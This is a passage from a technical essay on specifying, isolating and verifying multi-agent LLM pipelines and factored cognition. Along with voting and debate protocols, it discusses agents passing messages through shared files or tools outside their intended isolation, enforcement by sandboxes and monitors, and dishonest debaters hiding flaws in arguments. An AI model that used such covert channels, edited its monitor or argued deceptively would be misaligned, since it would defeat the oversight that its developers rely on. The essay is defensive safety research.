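These figures are weak evidence of how many agents are broken. More than half of the files (441) were for CrewAI, a framework in which developers define tools in Python code and the framework's own code detects when a task is finished. Liu later revised the rule about ending the loop to allow for such mechanisms. Under the revised rule, 300 of the 483 files counted as normal, 95 got a warning because a step limit would cut the loop off, and 88 still had an error. Based on the published counts for the other errors, this revision alone would reduce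 the 94 per cent to at most about 51 per cent.

Of the 394 files for other frameworks, 88 per cent were incomplete. Liu checked 50 of the reported errors in these files by searching the repositories for the missing information. In 27 cases it was missing from the code too. In the other 23, the code or an environment variable supplied it, so the tool's *precision*, the share of its findings that are real, was 54 per cent. Precision was lowest for empty prompts, where only 11 of 28 findings were real.

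Liu then added a program that reads the Python code in the same repository. It accounted for 22 of the 23 false alarms, which raised precision to 96 per cent. In a larger sample of 175 findings, precision rose from 51 to 100 per cent, but the program also dismissed one real finding. The 100 per cent score is weaker evidence than it seems because Liu decided what was correct for the 75 CrewAI findings from general knowledge of the framework, without inspecting each file. The published numbers also aren't entirely consistent, since 14 of the 50 sampled errors concerned the step limit, but the full survey lists only one such error.

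The rules do detect missing fields. When Liu introduced 42 faults into ten working configurations, the tool found all of them and raised no false alarms on the originals. But Liu states that an incomplete configuration won't necessarily fail at run time. For example, the framework may supply a default model. The calculus treats an agent with an empty system prompt as undefined, but a model without a system prompt can still answer the user's message. Nobody ran the 835 agents to see which ones failed.

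The survey is therefore good evidence that much of an agent's meaning is in its code, though it is poor evidence of widespread defects. Liu calls this a design weakness because it makes agents harder to audit, and recommends keeping the whole definition in one place. Splitting the definition between file and code is also a problem for anyone who analyses the file alone. One of the CrewAI files describes a "Senior Research Analyst" with an empty list of tools, and Liu's compiler translates it into a single model call. If the accompanying Python code gives the analyst a web browser, a proof that the translated program never contacts the network would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to the agent that runs.

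### Connections missing from the description

A description can also omit a connection that no developer intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were meant to be isolated.

In the original example, suppose that both answerers can use a tool that reads and writes files, and that the first leaves its answer where the second finds it. The diagram then lacks a path:

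```
in the diagram:   s1 -> a1              s2 -> a2
missing:          a1 -> shared file -> a2
```

Without the missing path, d-separation implies that once both subquestions are known, the first subanswer carries no information about the second:

$$a_1 \perp a_2 \mid s_1, s_2.$$

The shared file means that the second answer can depend on the first, so the formula for the pipeline's distribution should use $p(a_2 \mid s_2, a_1)$ instead of $p(a_2 \mid s_2)$. If each answerer is wrong in 10 per cent of runs, both are wrong in 1 per cent of runs when they are independent, but in 10 per cent when the second copies the first.

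The message chart fails in the same way. It shows the two `answer` events as concurrent, so neither should have been able to affect the other. The vector clocks that monitor causal order wouldn't reveal the connection either, because text in a file carries no clock. Bollig and colleagues note that the independence of the first two assessments in their medical workflow is visible in the workflow itself and needs no enforcement during the run. That is reasonable if each assessment is a plain model call with the patient's notes as input, but it would be unsafe if a developer let both models write comments in the patient's record.

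Other claims survive the shared file. If developers grade the first answerer only against its own reference, it still has no instrumental control incentive on the second answer. But if the person or model that writes the reference also reads the file, there is a new path:

```
a1 -> shared file -> r1 -> u1
```

The answerer may now gain by influencing its own reference, which the original diagram ruled out. The rule about sending is more robust because it doesn't depend on the answerers being isolated. It fails only if the file lets someone reach the user without the send tool.

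### Enforcing the description

Developers can keep a specification accurate, whatever an agent chooses to do, by making the system refuse anything the specification forbids. *ETAS* (2026) presents a language built on this idea, in which an agent *requests* an operation and the host program either carries it out or refuses it. The developer lists the tools a model may call and the operations it may request, and a finite-state monitor checks the order of the requests. The same rules apply whether the host changes a code repository or only simulates the change, so developers can test a policy safely.

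The scaffold could run each answerer call in a separate sandbox with no network or shared storage, passing in one subquestion and taking out one answer. The missing arrow between answerers would then follow from the sandbox setup, which developers could inspect without guessing how the agents will behave.

This works only if the enforcement covers every route by which one call can affect another. Text could pass between answerers through files, messages, a cache, or a log quoted in later prompts. It could also pass through a tool that appears only to read data, such as a search service that displays recent queries. In ELBA, the typed system from *Language-Based Agent Control*, a new sub-agent's prompt contains only the task and data that its parent passes to it, which suits factored cognition. But the sub-agent can call the same functions as its parent. If these include reading and writing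 in one directory, two sub-agents could exchange notes there without violating any type. The developer would have to give each one a different directory, or a result type that permits no file access.

Enforcement must also cover all the code that runs, including the scaffold's retry logic and any program that an agent starts. A rule that checks shell commands against a list of forbidden files does not protect a file that the agent can open from a Python program. An operating system's sandbox can block this because it confines the whole process, although its limits are usually coarser than those a type can express. *Language-Based Agent Control* treats sandboxes and types as complementary. Agents must not be able to edit the monitor or its list of permissions. In the changed example, every new splitter must start with limits at least as strict as those of the splitter that created it.

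Even complete enforcement controls only which connections exist, not what a permitted message contains. Developers can look for leaks by planting a unique phrase in one answerer's prompt and searching every other prompt and output for it. If the phrase turns up in another answerer's prompt, the two aren't isolated. The search finds only exact text, so it misses a paraphrase.

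## Whether guarantees for the parts add up in factored cognition

Even if a scaffold isolates its answerers and developers have measured how often each call is right, the final answer can still be wrong. Factored cognition also relies on the assumption that many small steps, each of which someone could check, combine into a whole that people can trust. This assumption has two precise versions, one much weaker than the other.

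### Finding a decomposition and checking one

The stronger version is that HCH, the idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves, returns the right answer to every question.

The weaker version concerns an ideal debate between two debaters of unlimited ability. The first debater gives an answer and an *explanation*, which is a list of statements $s_1, \dots, s_n$ plus the statement that these together imply the answer. The second debater picks any item on the list, including the implication. The first debater then explains that item in the same way or ends the debate, and wins only if a human judge can confidently verify the last item picked. Write $d(s)$ for how hard the judge finds it to verify statement $s$, and $c$ for the hardest statement the judge can manage. The hypothesis is that every right answer has a tree of explanations in which

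$$d(\ell) \le c \quad \text{for every leaf } \ell.$$

This requires only that a good tree exists, whereas HCH also has to find one. For example, the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes depends on the claim that, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it. A judge with school mathematics can follow the construction (multiply the listed primes, add one, and take a prime factor of the result), but few people who didn't know the proof would think to ask for it. A debater who knows the proof supplies the claim, while someone in the HCH tree has to come up with it. Conversely, if HCH reaches a right answer through steps its workers could verify, the record of their consultations is roughly a tree of the required kind.

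The weaker hypothesis gets its modesty from the debaters. They can search every possible explanation, and no real model can.

### What small error rates do to a large tree

Suppose a question is split in two repeatedly, through five levels, to give 32 leaf questions, and the final answer is right only if all 32 leaf answers are right. If each step has an error rate of $e$ and errors are independent, the tree succeeds with probability $(1-e)^{32}$, counting only errors in the leaf answers. The 31 splits and 31 combinations can also go wrong, which brings the total to 94 steps.

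| Error rate per step | All 32 leaves right | All 94 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 91.0% |
| 1% | 72.5% | 38.9% |
| 5% | 19.4% | 0.8% |

The combining steps belong in the count because they can fail even when every subanswer is correct. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 measurement by Press and colleagues in which models got about 40 per cent of questions wrong even though they had answered every subquestion correctly.

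When one model makes all the calls, its errors often share a cause, as with a monitor's labels. If each of 32 leaves has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that all are right can be anywhere from 68 per cent, if no two errors ever occur in the same run, to 99 per cent, if the errors always occur together. Shared errors therefore tend to help when a task needs every leaf to be right, but they make voting less effective at removing errors.

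Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, repeat each step until one reply has $k$ more votes than any other. If the right reply has probability $p > 0.5$ and there is a single wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With a 5 per cent error rate and $k = 3$, each leaf is correct 99.985 per cent of the time. The 32-leaf tree then succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time instead of 19 per cent, using about 3.3 calls per leaf. The margin $k$ needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

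The formula assumes that the votes on a step are independent. Suppose instead that the model always gets one question in twenty wrong, in the same way each time. The measured error rate is still 5 per cent, but every vote repeats the mistake, and the tree succeeds 19 per cent of the time however many votes the developers buy. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the exact condition for a large vote to settle on the right answer, which is that the right answer must be more probable than each rival. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time wins if its wrong answers are scattered and loses if they agree. For numerical estimates that are averaged, the same work calculates how many independent answers $N$ correlated ones are worth:

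$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

At a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, a hundred answers are worth fewer than five.

Correct programs rarely match word for word, so voting helps little with code. *DIANOIA* (2026) found that a vote among five samples added only 2 points on basic Python problems.

### Tracing a failure to one step

Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* is the early practical case for factoring, written when models were weak enough that most hard tasks needed several calls. A developer starts with a crude split of the task, runs it on papers with known answers, and inspects each failed run in ICE to find the step that went wrong, then improves that step and repeats.

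The placebo task shows how informative the record can be. The two-step baseline misjudged whether 14 trials had a placebo, and each time the selection step had missed the paragraph that stated it most clearly. Reppert and colleagues added two remedies. The first examined each group in the trial, and the second put the question to every paragraph and combined the replies. Accuracy rose to 98 per cent, and the records showed that nearly all of the gain came from the second remedy.

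| Task | Baseline | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| What groups did the trial have? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Some of the test sets were small (20 papers for describing the placebo), and a simple keyword search scored 94 per cent on the first task, though only 10 per cent on the second. On the fourth task, the original answering step limited the whole pipeline. It reached only 77 per cent even when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs by hand, so better paragraph selection alone could not have raised the score above that.

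In every case the developers had the correct answer to compare with, so they knew when a run had failed and could then use the record to find which step had failed. For a question that nobody can answer independently, they would have to check every step.

### A million steps, and 195

Meyerson and colleagues used their voting scheme on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, made each move in a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini with a margin of three votes, and completed the puzzle without an error. A model that makes one error per thousand moves would almost certainly have failed within ten thousand moves.

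Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The prompt contained the full strategy, so each position had one correct next move. The position was a short, complete summary of everything that had happened. Two replies agreed only if they matched exactly. Because the right move was known for every position, the researchers could measure the error rate in advance. In two runs over 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong both times. The scaffold also discarded replies that were very long or badly formatted. When a parser repaired the formatting instead, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps, which suggests that a badly formatted reply is a sign of confused reasoning.

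The same approach failed on a much shorter puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of $n$ pieces by slides and jumps, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) again put the strategy in the prompt and used a separate call for each move. Most moves had almost no errors, but from $n = 12$ o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and voting selected the wrong move. Each call received only the current position, so no later call could detect the error and recover.

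The remedy restores some of the context that factoring removes. If several samples disagree about a move, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the scaffold takes a vote among these plans. With this method, o4-mini could solve $n = 13$, which takes 195 moves, whereas isolated calls failed beyond $n = 11$. If all the samples agree, the scaffold accepts the move without looking ahead, so it can still miss a mistake they share. Different models made mistakes on largely different moves, so votes from several models might catch more.

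A few lines of ordinary code can solve either puzzle using a known strategy. Results were less clear on a task closer to office work. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided a value-added tax decision into five steps and used a rule engine to supply the correct result for each. A single worker that did all five steps was right in 72 per cent of runs, while five separate workers were right in 77 per cent. Two intermediate arrangements reached 83 per cent, but with only 40 cases, their lead over the five workers did not meet the threshold Santos had set in advance. The single worker tended to fail first when deciding which country's rules applied, while the five workers tended to fail first at the last step, which draws on all the others.

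Santos then deliberately introduced faults. Timeouts did little harm under any arrangement, but a single false record in the correct format lowered accuracy in all of them, with the largest drop where the work was most divided.

### Checking one step of a long argument

Voting improves the individual steps, while research on *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, studies whether a person can trust a long computation after checking only a little of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the task as a set of instructions that sometimes call for a human judgement. In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of the solution, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater wins in either role, so a fixed number of human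 judgements is enough to check a solution of any length. The debate is *doubly efficient* because the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the task, and the judge needs far less.

Real judgements vary from person to person. Suppose the first debater, reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at that study, and the debater wins if about three quarters of them agree that it is flawed. The theorem for this case requires that small shifts in opinion don't change the conclusion much. If the chance of a "yes" on each judgement shifts by at most $\delta$, the chance that the whole task ends in "yes" must shift by less than $K\delta$. The number of human judgements then grows with $K^2$ and not with the length of the solution. The authors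 checked this theorem in Lean. However, it only describes how the number grows, and the constants in the printed protocol imply some 20 million judgements even when $K = 1$.

The protocol makes two demanding assumptions. Both debaters must predict human judgement accurately at every step, and someone must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

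Recursive debate drops the second premise by expanding only the branch in dispute, as the ideal debate does. It has a serious weakness when the debaters have limited ability, which Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* calls the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to $\sqrt{x}$ into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. This is false for only one range. The opponent can learn from a fast test that $x$ isn't prime, but to win, the opponent has to identify the range that contains a factor, which is as hard as factoring $x$, and the dishonest debater doesn't know which range it is either.

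*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. A *prover* splits the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the *estimator*, gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the direction correctly. At the bottom of the tree of subclaims, a human judgement replaces the estimate.

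In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor and still be certain that one of them contains a factor. The prover can't identify which probability to challenge, so it gains very little from the trick.

The guarantee has two halves. An honest prover with a suitable decomposition of depth $D$ can expect a payoff of at least $1/\rho^{D+1}$ against any estimator. For every prover strategy, there is also an estimator, needing only moderately more computation than the prover, that holds the prover's average payoff to

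$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is right}]}{\rho^{D+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small error. A prover that often lies therefore earns less than one that doesn't. This holds on average over a set of questions, so the judge may still favour the wrong side on a particular one.

A decomposition is suitable if the prover can answer every subquestion and the conclusion is *stable*, meaning that if each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. For a majority verdict among studies, two thirds of which favour a drug, $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. For 32 subanswers that must all be right, $\rho$ is 32, as in the earlier case where 1 per cent errors never coincided and 32 per cent of runs failed. Training needs on the order of $\rho^D$ debates before it produces a useful signal, so for an argument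 in which everything must hold, the protocol saves no work over checking every leaf. The number of subclaims per split, $q$, must also be small, because the estimator's work grows with $2^{3q}$, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

If no stable decomposition exists, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one gains nothing. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability after three of the authors found that the original definition had led to an error in the main theorem. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Beth Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods.

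Debate also assumes two models of similar ability, one of them truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) uses a single prover instead, but requires the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its result survives when a small fraction of the human judgements change. If that fraction is 10 per cent, a prover must falsify more than a tenth of the judgements to produce a false result, and 44 random checks would catch this with 99 per cent probability, however many judgements there are. The prover has to commit to its list of judgements before the checks begin, which the paper ensures with checksums or cryptography. But some computations depend on every judgement being right, and for those the verifier has to check them all.

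A whole can be more reliable than its parts if voting makes every step almost perfect, or if the conclusion can survive some mistakes. MAKER succeeded through voting on a puzzle where any single error would have caused failure. The proofs save human effort on tasks that tolerate some mistakes, such as a review of many studies. A long legal or strategic argument may meet neither condition if its steps are matters of judgement and each one is essential.

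### What the notations add, and the premise they lack

Types establish that the parts fit together, but they would accept the false tax record that Santos planted.

Traces let developers find the step that failed, as ICE did, once they know that the answer is wrong.

Probabilistic programs carry uncertainty from one step to the next and can track how errors are related. If a pipeline passed on only a 90 per cent probability for each of the ten ranges that it contains no factor, and treated these probabilities as independent, the combiner would calculate a 35 per cent chance that $x$ is prime. The joint distribution gives the correct figure of zero.

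Influence diagrams show each part's incentives. A diagram of prover-estimator debate would show that human judgement enters the rewards only in the last round, while earlier rewards depend on the estimator's own later estimates.

None of these can show that a good decomposition exists, because each describes a decomposition that someone has already chosen. The splitter's type requires it to return two subquestions, but two useless ones satisfy it. A temporal formula can require a split before an answer, and a probabilistic program defines a distribution over the splits the model tends to write. The theorems about debate also assume a decomposition is given, and Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps before the run began.

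There is a substantial argument that good decompositions are hard to find using factored cognition. People often discover the useful question only after answering several less useful ones, and what they learn is hard to put into a short message. The example pipeline's splitter has to write both subquestions before it sees any answer. An HCH worker can ask subquestions one at a time, but has only 15 minutes. Asking a copy how best to split the question doesn't avoid the difficulty, since finding the best split may be as hard as answering the question.

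The main reply is that scale could replace insight. Suppose a million explanations are possible and only one is easy to verify. A worker who can examine a hundred has a one in ten thousand chance of finding it, but the 10,101 workers in a two-level tree could cover the whole list if they divided it up. Much deeper trees could search far more, and iterated amplification is meant to approximate trees too large for anyone to run. This works only if the workers can recognise a good explanation when they see one, and if training copies each level accurately.

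Developers can at least find out where the difficulty lies for a particular kind of question. They could have experts write subquestions for a sample of questions with known answers, then run the example pipeline once with the experts' subquestions and once with the splitter's. If the answers are right only with the experts' subquestions, a good decomposition exists and the splitter isn't finding it. If they are wrong both times, the answerers or the combiner may be at fault, or the question may not divide into two parts that separate answerers can handle.
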